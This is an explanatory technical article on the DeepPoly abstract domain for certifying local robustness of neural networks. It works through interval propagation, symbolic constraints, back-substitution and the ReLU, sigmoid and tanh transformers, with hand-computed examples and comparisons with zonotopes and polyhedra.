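# The DeepPoly abstract domain and back-substitution to the input layer

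## What does a verifier have to prove about a neural network?

DeepPoly is a method for proving that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a region. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced it at ETH Zurich in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. It belongs to neural network verification, a field that takes many of its tools from the older field of program verification. DeepPoly works through a network neuron by neuron, keeping two linear constraints and a numerical interval for each, until it has bounds on the output. Programs that do this kind of work are called verifiers or certifiers, and Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, call DeepPoly one of the most widely used.

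### A network as a list of assignments

A feedforward network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel intensities of an image, and returns another list. It computes the output through a series of layers, without loops. Each number in a layer is the value of one neuron.

Because there are no loops, the whole network is a short program with one line per neuron. Give every value a number, starting with the inputs. Each variable then gets its value exactly once, from variables with smaller numbers, and four kinds of line are enough for the networks that DeepPoly handles:

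- **Affine:** $x_i \leftarrow v + \sum_{j<i} w_j x_j$, a weighted sum plus a constant. The convolutional layers common in image networks are also of this kind, with most weights zero and the rest repeated.
- **ReLU:** $x_i \leftarrow \max(0, x_j)$, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero.
- **Sigmoid or tanh:** $x_i \leftarrow g(x_j)$, where $g$ is one of two smooth S-shaped curves.
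- **Max-pooling:** $x_i \leftarrow \max_{j \in J} x_j$, the largest value in some group $J$ of neurons.

Diagrams of networks usually draw a weighted sum and the ReLU after it as a single neuron. Here they are two variables. Singh and colleagues use this small network, with inputs $x_1, x_2$ and outputs $x_{11}, x_{12}$, as their running example:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_3 &\leftarrow x_1 + x_2, & x_4 &\leftarrow x_1 - x_2,\\
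x_5 &\leftarrow \max(0, x_3), & x_6 &\leftarrow \max(0, x_4),\\
x_7 &\leftarrow x_5 + x_6, & x_8 &\leftarrow x_5 - x_6,\\
x_9 &\leftarrow \max(0, x_7), & x_{10} &\leftarrow \max(0, x_8),\\
x_{11} &\leftarrow x_9 + x_{10} + 1, & x_{12} &\leftarrow x_{10}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Real weights look more like 0.031, but whole numbers make it possible to follow the arithmetic by hand.

### Local robustness

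A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the highest output. The small network above predicts class 1 when $x_{11} > x_{12}$ and class 2 when $x_{11} < x_{12}$.

Accurate classifiers can change their answer after a tiny change to the input. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) shows a handwritten 0 that an ordinary network classifies as a 9 after an attacker adds a little well-chosen noise. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and a network is locally robust around a particular input if there are none nearby.

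To make "near" precise, take an image $x_0$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, and allow every pixel to move up or down by at most $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The resulting set of images is the $L_\infty$ ball around $x_0$ (the $L_\infty$ norm of a change is the size of its largest single component). Geometrically it is a box, since each pixel simply ranges over an interval. The network $f$ is robust on this box if it gives the correct class $y$ everywhere in it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the condition as a positive margin over every other class:

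$$\min_{i \neq y}\,\bigl(f_y(x) - f_i(x)\bigr) > 0 \quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

With ten classes, a verifier must prove that nine differences stay positive over the whole box. A difference of two outputs is affine, so the verifier can append it to the program as another line. For the small network, this line is $x_{13} \leftarrow x_{11} - x_{12}$. To prove that the network assigns every input in the box to class 1, the verifier finds a lower bound on $x_{13}$ and checks that it is greater than zero.

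A proof of this kind covers one image and one radius. It doesn't cover the next image, or a rotated copy of the same image if the rotation changes some pixel's value by more than $\varepsilon$. DeepPoly can also prove other conditions on inputs and outputs, but somebody has to write them down first. Albarghouthi (2021), in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, counts writing these conditions among the hardest and least discussed problems in the field.

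### Why testing cannot settle the question

The box contains too many images for a verifier to run the network on each one. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If each pixel could take only two values, there would already be $2^{784}$ images to try, or about $10^{236}$. Real pixels can take many more values. Gehr and colleagues count the ways of brightening just 84 pixels of one digit, with intensities stored as 64-bit numbers, and get more than $10^{1154}$.

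An adversarial attack searches for counterexamples far better than random testing does, because it uses the network's gradients to steer towards inputs that might fool it. Finding a counterexample proves that the network is not robust on that box, but finding none does not prove that it is robust, because the attack may have missed one.

Attacks can miss counterexamples that exist. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify points chosen in advance but classify nearby points correctly. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that every attack missed. In the two networks where they measured it, the planted points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from the boundary where the answer becomes correct again, in boxes with radii of 0.5 and 0.2, so an attack had to land in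 a very thin region to find them. These networks are artificial, so the experiment doesn't tell us how often ordinary networks contain such points, but it shows that a failed attack doesn't prove there are no counterexamples.

### Pushing a whole box through the network

Abstract interpretation handles all the inputs in one pass instead of enumerating them. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in the 1970s to analyse programs. The exact set of values that a network can produce is usually too hard to compute, so the method uses a simpler set that contains it.

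An abstract domain is a family of simple descriptions that each stand for a set of possible neuron values. Each description is an abstract element $a$, and the set of values it allows is its concretization, $\gamma(a)$. In the interval domain, which is the easiest to work with, an abstract element is a pair of numbers $l_i \le u_i$ for each variable $x_i$, and its concretization is the box of all points with $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$.

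The second ingredient is a rule for each kind of line in the program, telling the verifier how to update the abstract element. This rule is the abstract transformer. For intervals the rules are short:

- For an affine line, the smallest possible sum uses $l_j$ wherever the weight $w_j$ is positive and $u_j$ wherever it is negative. The largest possible sum uses the opposite ends.
- ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so the new interval is $[g(l_j), g(u_j)]$.
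- For max-pooling, take the largest of the lower bounds and the largest of the upper bounds.

A transformer has to be sound, meaning that it leaves out no value the network can produce. Write $T_f(S)$ for the set of results when the operation $f$ acts on every point of a set $S$, and $T_f^{\#}$ for the abstract transformer. Soundness is then the requirement that

$$T_f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(T_f^{\#}(a)) \quad\text{for every abstract element } a.$$

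If the rule for each line is sound, applying the rules in order gives a final abstract element whose concretization contains every output the network can reach from the starting box. If every point in that set satisfies the property, then the network satisfies it for every input in the box.

The final set often contains extra points that no input produces, so it is called an over-approximation. These points can't cause a false proof, because the verifier has to show that every point in the set satisfies the property. But they can make a proof fail when the property is true.

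### What intervals lose

Take one input $x_1$ in $[0, 1]$ and two further neurons:

$$x_2 \leftarrow -x_1, \qquad x_3 \leftarrow x_1 + x_2.$$

The output is $x_1 - x_1$, which is zero for every input. The interval rules give the exact range for $x_2$, $[-1, 0]$. For $x_3$, they add the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately to get $[0 + (-1),\ 1 + 0] = [-1, 1]$.

To reach the upper end, $x_1$ would have to be 1 while $x_2$ was 0, so the input would have to be 1 and 0 at once. The true pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ lie on a diagonal line, but the box contains the whole square around it, because two separate intervals cannot record that one value is the negative of the other. Albarghouthi, whose textbook has this example, calls the interval domain non-relational for that reason. In interval arithmetic, this is called the dependency problem.

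The running example has the same problem as $x - x$. Let both inputs range over $[-1, 1]$. The interval rules give $[-2, 2]$ for $x_3$ and $x_4$, then $[0, 2]$ for $x_5$ and $x_6$, then $[0, 4]$ for $x_7$ and $[-2, 2]$ for $x_8$. The second pair of ReLUs leaves $x_9$ in $[0, 4]$ and $x_{10}$ in $[0, 2]$. The outputs $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$ lie in $[1, 7]$ and $[0, 2]$, so the margin $x_{13} = x_{11} - x_{12}$ lies in $[-1, 7]$. The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails.

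The margin is $(x_9 + x_{10} + 1) - x_{10} = x_9 + 1$. Since $x_9$ is never negative, the margin is always at least 1 and the network is robust on the whole box. Interval propagation failed to prove this because $x_{10}$ feeds both outputs, and subtracting their intervals doesn't cancel it.

Interval bounds lose more precision in deeper networks, because each layer starts from intervals that earlier layers have already loosened. A more precise domain has to track some of the dependencies between neurons, using little enough computation to handle thousands of neurons.

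### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Interval propagation and DeepPoly are both incomplete verifiers. They return either "proved" or "unknown", and "unknown" can mean either that the network has a real counterexample or that it is robust but the computed bounds are too loose to prove it. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

(The phrase "false positive" is a trap here. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), use it for a true property that a verifier fails to prove, whereas *FAME* (2026) uses it for a false property that a verifier claims to have proved. The first is incompleteness. The second is unsoundness, which is much worse.)

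Exact verification, which is what a complete verifier does, is NP-complete, as *E-Globe* (2026) notes, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. In a ReLU network, each ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive splits the problem into two cases, so the number of cases can double with each such ReLU. In 2019 Singh and colleagues put the limit of complete verifiers at a few hundred hidden neurons. In 2021 Albarghouthi put the limit of the best methods based on constraint solving at around a hundred thousand ReLUs, which was still small compared with the largest networks of the time.

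Repeatedly splitting the input range can make an incomplete verifier complete. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a tiny network with inputs $x \in [4, 6]$ and $y \in [1, 5]$, whose hidden neurons compute $2x + 3y$ and $x + y$ and whose output is their difference. The true output range is $[6, 16]$, but plain intervals give $[0, 22]$, which is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Splitting the range of $y$ at 3 and treating the halves separately gives $[2, 16]$ and $[6, 20]$, which is enough. The paper also proves that the excess width goes to zero as the pieces get smaller. However, halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image produces $2^{784}$ boxes, which is again far too many to check, so practical tools choose carefully what to split. Singh and colleagues point out that repeated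 splitting of the input would make DeepPoly complete as well.

A complete verifier that runs out of time also leaves the question unsettled, so in practice it differs less from an incomplete one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the field's annual competition gave a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and a 150-point penalty for a wrong answer. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast linear bounds of the same general type as DeepPoly's with a search that splits the problem into cases, so better bounds from an incomplete method also reduce the searching a complete one has to do.

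### Before DeepPoly

DeepPoly grew out of earlier work at ETH Zurich. In 2018, AI2 applied abstract interpretation to convolutional networks and got its best results with zonotopes, shapes that describe each neuron as a weighted sum of shared noise terms. Intervals have no shared terms, so they can't capture how one value depends on another. With zonotopes, if $x_1$ is $0.5 + 0.5\epsilon_1$ with $\epsilon_1$ between $-1$ and $1$, then $-x_1$ is $-0.5 - 0.5\epsilon_1$, and the two add up to exactly 0. But AI2's general-purpose ReLU rule was slow and imprecise. Later that year, DeepZ kept the zonotopes, replaced that rule with a faster one designed for ReLU, and added rules for sigmoid and tanh. DeepPoly followed in January 2019, using linear constraints instead of zonotopes.

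## What does DeepPoly record about each neuron?

For each neuron $x_i$, DeepPoly keeps two linear expressions, $L_i$ and $U_i$, and two numbers, $l_i$ and $u_i$. The expressions are the symbolic constraints, which bound $x_i$ from below and above in terms of earlier neurons. The numbers are the concrete bounds, and together they form an ordinary interval. In the running example, with both inputs in $[-1, 1]$, the entry for the ReLU $x_5 \leftarrow \max(0, x_3)$ is

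$$0 \le x_5 \le 0.5\,x_3 + 1, \qquad l_5 = 0, \quad u_5 = 2.$$

The interval domain would keep only the numeric bounds, $x_3 \in [-2, 2]$ and $x_5 \in [0, 2]$. These intervals allow $x_5$ to be 2 when $x_3$ is $-2$. The symbolic upper constraint rules this out because its value at $x_3 = -2$ is 0, which is also the ReLU's output there.

### The formal definition

Once the verifier has processed $n$ variables, the abstract element is a tuple $a = \langle L, U, l, u \rangle$. For each $i$ from 1 to $n$, both $L_i$ and $U_i$ have the form

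$$v + \sum_{j<i} w_j x_j,$$

with their own constant $v$ and weights $w_j$. (In the original paper, Singh and colleagues write $a^{\le}_i$ and $a^{\ge}_i$ for these.) The definition lets the constants and the concrete bounds be infinite, to cover a variable with no known limit, but in a network whose inputs have finite ranges every neuron has finite bounds.

The concretization is the set of points that satisfy all the symbolic constraints:

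$$\gamma(a) = \{\,x \in \mathbb{R}^n \;:\; L_i(x) \le x_i \le U_i(x) \text{ for all } i\,\}.$$

A point in this set assigns a value to every neuron, including the input and hidden neurons. Running the network on an input produces one such point. In the running example, the two inputs determine the other ten values, so the points the network can produce form a two-dimensional surface in a twelve-dimensional space, with creases where ReLUs switch on. $\gamma(a)$ is a polyhedron that contains this surface.

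The numbers $l_i$ and $u_i$ don't appear in the formula for $\gamma(a)$. A separate requirement, the domain invariant, connects them to it:

$$\gamma(a) \subseteq [l_1, u_1] \times \dots \times [l_n, u_n].$$

So any point that satisfies the symbolic constraints must also lie within the concrete bounds. Here are some of the entries that DeepPoly computes for the running example:

| Neuron | $L_i$ | $U_i$ | $[l_i, u_i]$ |
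|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (input) | $-1$ | $1$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| $x_3 \leftarrow x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_5 \leftarrow \max(0, x_3)$ | $0$ | $0.5x_3 + 1$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_7 \leftarrow x_5 + x_6$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | $[0, 3]$ |
| $x_8 \leftarrow x_5 - x_6$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_9 \leftarrow \max(0, x_7)$ | $x_7$ | $x_7$ | $[0, 3]$ |
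| $x_{10} \leftarrow \max(0, x_8)$ | $0$ | $0.5x_8 + 1$ | $[0, 2]$ |

For an affine neuron, $L_i$ and $U_i$ both equal the affine expression that the network computes, so the symbolic constraints are exact. The constraints on $x_9$ are also exact, because $x_7$ is never negative and the ReLU passes it through unchanged. In this network, $L_i$ and $U_i$ differ only at the inputs, which vary, and at the unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be negative or positive. Back-substitution gives an upper bound of 3 on $x_7$, where interval propagation gave 4.

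### What the invariant forbids

The invariant sometimes forces DeepPoly to store a weaker concrete bound than it could otherwise use. For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly uses either 0 or the ReLU's input as the lower constraint. Suppose it had used $x_5 \ge x_3$ in the entry above. A ReLU's output is never negative, so $l_5 = 0$ would still be a correct bound. But the symbolic constraints would allow $x_3 = -2$, $x_5 = -1$, and the invariant would fail because $-1$ is outside $[0, 2]$. Singh and colleagues therefore set $l_5 = -2$.

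Otherwise, if $x_5$ fed into a second ReLU, the verifier would conclude from $l_5 = 0$ that this ReLU never changes its input, and would record its output as exactly $x_5$. At the point with $x_5 = -1$, the correct output is 0, which the new entry excludes. No input to the network produces that point, but soundness as defined earlier covers every point in $\gamma(a)$, so the transformer would be unsound.

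Two later papers differ from the original. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta et al., 2021) describes the same domain but with $l_5 = 0$ stored alongside $x_5 \ge x_3$. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita et al., 2024), which presents a language for writing certifiers, defines the set of allowed values using all four bounds instead of just the symbolic ones. That definition excludes the points with negative $x_5$, and the invariant holds automatically. Storing $l_5 = 0$ doesn't lead to false proofs, since $x_5 \ge 0$ on every real run of the network, but the proof of soundness then has to use the four-bound definition.

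### Why constraints refer only to earlier neurons

$L_i$ and $U_i$ may use only variables with smaller numbers, matching the order in which the network computes its values. The network never overwrites a variable or loops, so earlier constraints stay true. When the verifier reaches $x_i$, it copies the entries for $x_1$ to $x_{i-1}$ unchanged and appends one for $x_i$. Analyzing an ordinary program is harder because overwriting a variable or going round a loop can make an old constraint false.

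The ordering also guarantees that back-substitution ends. The verifier replaces $x_7$ by $x_5 + x_6$, then replaces $x_5$ and $x_6$ by expressions in $x_3$ and $x_4$. Each step moves towards the inputs, which have constant bounds. If the entry for $x_3$ could mention $x_5$ while the entry for $x_5$ mentioned $x_3$, the verifier could substitute one into the other forever.

The entries for neurons in the same layer don't refer to each other, so the verifier can compute them all in parallel. Singh and colleagues give this as one reason the method suits GPUs.

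The inequality $x_3 \le x_5$ gives both an upper bound on $x_3$ and a lower bound on $x_5$, but because of the ordering, DeepPoly can record it only as a lower bound on $x_5$. It keeps only one such bound, so it must choose between $x_3 \le x_5$ and $x_5 \ge 0$.

### Why there is only one constraint on each side

The smallest convex set that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle. For $x_5$ its sides are

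$$x_5 \ge 0, \qquad x_5 \ge x_3, \qquad x_5 \le 0.5\,x_3 + 1.$$

This is the triangle relaxation. It has two true and useful lower constraints, but DeepPoly keeps only one. Singh and colleagues drop the other to prevent the number of constraints from growing too quickly during back-substitution.

Take $x_7 \leftarrow x_5 + x_6$, and suppose that both ReLUs kept the whole triangle. A lower bound on the sum needs a lower bound on $x_5$ and one on $x_6$. There are two choices for each, so there are four combinations:

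$$x_7 \ge 0, \qquad x_7 \ge x_3, \qquad x_7 \ge x_4, \qquad x_7 \ge x_3 + x_4.$$

None of the four is redundant. The true value of $x_7$ always equals the largest of the four right-hand sides, and each one is the largest somewhere in the input box:

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Largest right-hand side | $x_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 0)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $x_3$ | $1$ |
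| $(0, -1)$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $x_4$ | $1$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $1$ | $1$ | $x_3 + x_4$ | $2$ |

So the verifier couldn't tidy the list by deleting constraints that others imply.

Negative weights multiply the upper constraints in the same way. For $x_8 \leftarrow x_5 - x_6$, combining the one upper bound on $x_5$ with each of the two lower bounds on $x_6$ gives $x_8 \le 0.5x_3 + 1$ and $x_8 \le 0.5x_3 + 1 - x_4$. In general, a sum over unstable ReLUs with $p$ positive and $q$ negative coefficients gets $2^p$ lower constraints and $2^q$ upper constraints from one substitution. Fifty positive coefficients, which is modest for a fully connected layer, would give about $10^{15}$ lower constraints, and each would multiply again at the next layer of ReLUs on the way back to the input.

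Each neuron has one lower and one upper symbolic constraint, so each substitution produces a single expression. An abstract element over $n$ variables has $2n$ symbolic constraints, or 24 for the twelve variables of the running example.

The triangles alone don't cause the explosion. The method in the polyhedron chapter of *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* keeps all three sides of every triangle and adds them to a list, three per unstable ReLU. The list stays short because the constraints are never expanded into all their combinations. But to find a neuron's range, the verifier has to solve two linear programs (optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) over the whole list, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. Solving a linear program takes polynomial rather than exponential time, but solving two for each of thousands of neurons is slow. DeepPoly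 drops one side of each triangle so that it can find the range by substitution alone.

### Compared with intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra

Intervals are the special case of DeepPoly in which every $L_i$ and $U_i$ is a constant. DeepPoly can therefore describe any box, as well as relations that no box captures. In the earlier example with $x_2 \leftarrow -x_1$, intervals allowed a whole square, but DeepPoly records that $x_2$ equals $-x_1$, which leaves only the diagonal.

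Zonotopes also capture that diagonal, through their shared noise terms. In DeepZ, the entry for a neuron is a single expression in those terms,

$$\hat{x} = \alpha_0 + \sum_{k} \alpha_k \epsilon_k,$$

with each $\epsilon_k$ in $[-1, 1]$. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) writes both methods in the same programming language, and there the DeepZ entry is an interval plus one symbolic expression, where DeepPoly has two. With a zonotope, finding a neuron's range is easy: add the absolute values of the coefficients to $\alpha_0$, or subtract them from it. No substitution is necessary, because every expression already uses the same noise terms. On the other hand the expressions get longer, since each unstable ReLU adds a noise term of its own, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes. In the DeepZ paper,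 Singh and colleagues found that the analysis slowed down as the input box grew, because a larger box makes more ReLUs unstable.

More importantly, the two domains cover the graph of a ReLU with different shapes. A zonotope has only one expression per neuron, so it must use a parallelogram, whose upper and lower sides have the same slope. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes this parallelogram as the triangle with its lower side replaced by a line parallel to the upper one. DeepPoly's upper and lower lines can have different slopes, so it can use a triangle, although a larger one than the triangle relaxation.

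For a ReLU with input $x \in [-1, 3]$ and output $y$, DeepZ and DeepPoly both use the upper bound $y \le 0.75(x + 1)$. For the lower bound, DeepZ uses $y \ge 0.75x$ and DeepPoly uses $y \ge x$.

| Description | Area covered | Lowest output allowed | How the verifier finds a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 12 | $0$ | reads it off |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | 3 | $-0.75$ | adds up coefficients |
| DeepPoly | 2 | $-1$ | substitutes backwards |
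| Triangle relaxation | 1.5 | $0$ | solves linear programs |

DeepPoly's triangle never has a larger area than DeepZ's parallelogram. If $m$ is the smaller of $-l$ and $u$, and $M$ is the larger, the parallelogram has area $mM$ and the triangle has area $\tfrac{1}{2}m(m + M)$, which is at most $mM$ because $m \le M$. The areas are equal only when the input range is symmetric around zero, as it is for every unstable ReLU in the running example.

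But a smaller area doesn't make DeepPoly's bounds tighter everywhere. At $x = 3$ DeepPoly allows only the correct output, 3, while the parallelogram allows anything from 2.25 to 3. At $x = -1$ the parallelogram is tighter, with a lower bound of $-0.75$ against DeepPoly's $-1$. Even the box, with six times DeepPoly's area, has a better lowest output than either. So which shape lets a verifier prove more about a whole network depends on which parts of each shape matter in later layers. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen et al., 2020) calls DeepPoly more precise than zonotopes for analysing neural networks. That is a fair summary of the experiments but not a theorem, and the original DeepPoly paper includes a network on which DeepZ proved slightly more at some radii.

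The parallelogram would be a legal DeepPoly entry, with $L_i = 0.75x_j$, but DeepPoly's ReLU rule doesn't produce it. DeepPoly can't describe some other zonotopes. With two variables, a DeepPoly element is an interval for $x_1$ and a pair of lines that bound $x_2$, so it has at most four sides. A zonotope with three noise terms can be a hexagon.

General convex polyhedra include all of these shapes. A polyhedron can have any number of linear constraints, each involving any of the variables, and DeepPoly is a restricted form of it. Program analysers have used polyhedra since the 1970s, but Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2017), in *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*, state that the analysis takes exponential time and memory in the worst case. One cause is that standard algorithms describe a polyhedron by its corners as well as its faces. A box in $d$ dimensions has $2d$ faces but $2^d$ corners, so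 the input box for a single MNIST image would have $2^{784}$ corners. The method in the 2017 paper made the analysis of large programs, including Linux device drivers, between a hundred and a hundred thousand times faster by splitting the variables into groups that share no constraints. Few such splits are possible in a fully connected layer, because each neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer.

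Other restricted polyhedra existed before DeepPoly. Zones bound the difference of two variables, $x_i - x_j \le c$, and Octagons also bound their sum. Both work well for many programs, where the useful facts are often of the type "this index is smaller than that length". They suit networks badly because neither can express $x_5 \le 0.5x_3 + 1$, which has the coefficient 0.5, or a bound on a weighted sum of a hundred neurons.

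No convex set can represent an unstable ReLU exactly, however many constraints define it, so DeepPoly's convex constraints lose some precision. A convex set that contains two points also contains the line segment between them. For the ReLU on $[-1, 3]$, the graph includes $(-1, 0)$ and $(3, 3)$, so the set must include their midpoint, $(1, 1.5)$, although the ReLU of 1 is 1. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (2021) describes this loss of precision as the main difficulty with convex domains and uses shapes that need not be convex.

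### Why the numbers are there at all

The invariant ensures that the symbolic constraints imply the concrete bounds, so in principle DeepPoly could recompute the bounds on demand. It stores them because the rules for activation functions use them constantly.

Consider $x_{10} \leftarrow \max(0, x_8)$. The verifier first has to know whether $x_8$ can be negative, positive or both. If it can be both, the upper constraint on $x_{10}$ is the line

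$$U_{10} = \frac{u_8\,(x_8 - l_8)}{u_8 - l_8} = \frac{2\,(x_8 + 2)}{4} = 0.5\,x_8 + 1,$$

and the verifier can't write it down without $l_8$ and $u_8$. The symbolic entry for $x_8$ is $x_5 - x_6$, which doesn't give a range until the verifier has substituted back through the network. For one neuron, Singh and colleagues put the cost of that at $O(n_{\max}^2 \cdot L)$, where $n_{\max}$ is the number of variables in the widest layer and $L$ here is the number of layers. It is the most expensive step in the analysis. DeepPoly does it once, when it processes $x_8$, and saves the result. The ReLU then only has to look up two numbers, at a cost that doesn't depend on the size of the network.

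Stored bounds also let the verifier stop back-substitution at any earlier layer and insert that layer's concrete bounds, instead of continuing to the inputs. This saves time in a deep network but usually gives a wider range.

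## How does DeepPoly bound ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling?

DeepPoly represents an affine neuron exactly by copying the network's expression for it. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling are not linear, so each needs a rule that encloses its graph between two linear constraints. Each rule gives the linear constraints $L_i$ and $U_i$ and the concrete bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh each take a single input $x_j$, and below, $l$ and $u$ without subscripts are the concrete bounds the verifier has already computed for that input.

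### ReLU

| Input range | $L_i$ | $U_i$ | $l_i$ | $u_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u \le 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $l \ge 0$ | $x_j$ | $x_j$ | $l$ | $u$ |
| $l < 0 < u$ | $\lambda x_j$ | $\dfrac{u(x_j - l)}{u - l}$ | $\lambda l$ | $u$ |

The first two cases are exact.

For an unstable ReLU, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. No valid upper line can be lower anywhere between these points, because it must pass on or above both. The lower line $\lambda x_j$ is valid for every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, because it is at most $x_j$ when the input is positive and at most 0 when the input is negative. DeepPoly considers only $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, and uses the one that leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines.

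Let the input range over $[-1, 2]$. The upper line is $\tfrac{2}{3}(x_j + 1)$.

- With $\lambda = 0$, the region is a triangle with corners $(-1, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$. Its base is 3 and its height is 2, so its area is 3.
- With $\lambda = 1$, the corners are $(-1, -1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$. The vertical side has length 1 and the triangle is 3 wide, so its area is 1.5.

DeepPoly therefore takes $\lambda = 1$ and stores

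$$x_j \le x_i \le \tfrac{2}{3}(x_j + 1), \qquad l_i = -1, \quad u_i = 2.$$

The stored lower bound is $-1$ instead of 0 because of the domain invariant.

In general the areas are $\tfrac12 u(u - l)$ for $\lambda = 0$ and $\tfrac12(-l)(u - l)$ for $\lambda = 1$, so the rule only has to compare $u$ with $-l$. It picks $\lambda = 1$ when the positive part of the range is longer and $\lambda = 0$ otherwise, including when they are equal. Slopes between 0 and 1 can't do better by this measure. The area for any $\lambda$ is

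$$\tfrac12 (u - l)\bigl(u - \lambda (u + l)\bigr),$$

which is linear in $\lambda$, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. On $[-1, 2]$ it equals $3 - 1.5\lambda$.

As in the comparison with zonotopes, a smaller area doesn't guarantee a better proof. Suppose a later neuron needs a lower bound on $x_i$ alone, with the input still in $[-1, 2]$. Taking $\lambda = 0$ gives the exact bound, 0, while $\lambda = 1$ gives $-1$. If the later neuron instead computes $x_i - x_j$, whose true range is $[0, 1]$, then $\lambda = 1$ gives the exact lower bound, 0, while $\lambda = 0$ leaves $-x_j$, which can be as low as $-2$. The area rule chooses $\lambda = 1$ in both cases because it uses only $l$ and $u$, not the later layers.

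*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about minimum-area lines in general, which are best for one neuron but not necessarily for the bound on the network's output. α-CROWN, the bounding method inside the competition winner α,β-CROWN, treats $\lambda$ as an adjustable number for each neuron and improves the final bound by gradient descent. This requires running the whole analysis many times, whereas DeepPoly's rule needs one comparison per neuron.

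### Sigmoid and tanh

As in the interval domain, the concrete bounds come from the ends of the input range: $l_i = g(l)$ and $u_i = g(u)$, where $g$ is either function. The lines take more care. Both curves are steepest at zero, bending upwards to the left of it and downwards to the right. DeepPoly uses two slopes:

$$c = \frac{g(u) - g(l)}{u - l}, \qquad s = \min\bigl(g'(l),\, g'(u)\bigr).$$

Here $c$ is the slope of the chord joining the two ends of the curve, and $s$ is the smaller of the curve's slopes at those ends.

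| Input range | $L_i$ | $U_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| $l > 0$ | $g(l) + c\,(x_j - l)$ | $g(u) + s\,(x_j - u)$ |
| $u \le 0$ | $g(l) + s\,(x_j - l)$ | $g(u) + c\,(x_j - u)$ |
| $l \le 0 < u$ | $g(l) + s\,(x_j - l)$ | $g(u) + s\,(x_j - u)$ |

(If $l = u$, the input has a single value and both constraints are the constant $g(l)$.)

On a positive range the curve bends downwards, so its chord lies below it and is a valid lower constraint. On a negative range the curve bends upwards, so the chord lies above it and is a valid upper constraint. If zero lies strictly inside the range, the curve can cross its chord, so DeepPoly uses the slope $s$ for both lines. The curve gets flatter away from zero in both directions, so its slope within the range is never less than $s$. A line of slope $s$ through the curve's left endpoint therefore stays below the curve, and a line of the same slope through its right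 endpoint stays above it.

Take the sigmoid on $[-1, 2]$. Its values at the ends are about 0.269 and 0.881, and its slopes there are 0.197 and 0.105. So $s = 0.105$, and DeepPoly stores (to three decimals)

$$0.269 + 0.105\,(x_j + 1) \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; 0.881 + 0.105\,(x_j - 2), \qquad l_i = 0.269, \quad u_i = 0.881.$$

At $x_j = 0$ the sigmoid is 0.5, and the constraints allow any value from 0.374 to 0.671. The bounding lines are parallel, so the vertical gap between them is about 0.297 everywhere. An interval would have a gap of 0.612.

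On a positive range the bounds are much tighter. For the sigmoid on $[1, 2]$, the chord has slope 0.150 and the upper line has slope 0.105. The gap between them is 0.045 at $x_j = 1$ and shrinks to zero at $x_j = 2$.

The bounds are worse for tanh on $[-1, 2]$. Both lines use the smaller of the two endpoint slopes, which is 0.071 at 2, where tanh is nearly flat. The vertical gap between them is 1.51, compared with 1.73 for an interval, so the symbolic constraints add little.

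Much tighter lines exist. In the sigmoid example, the chord is very nearly a valid lower constraint: it has slope 0.204 and rises above the curve by at most 0.0003, close to the left end. Moving it down by that amount makes it valid. A second line with the same slope, moved up until it only touches the curve, is a valid upper constraint:

$$0.204\,x_j + 0.4726 \;\le\; \sigma(x_j) \;\le\; 0.204\,x_j + 0.5274.$$

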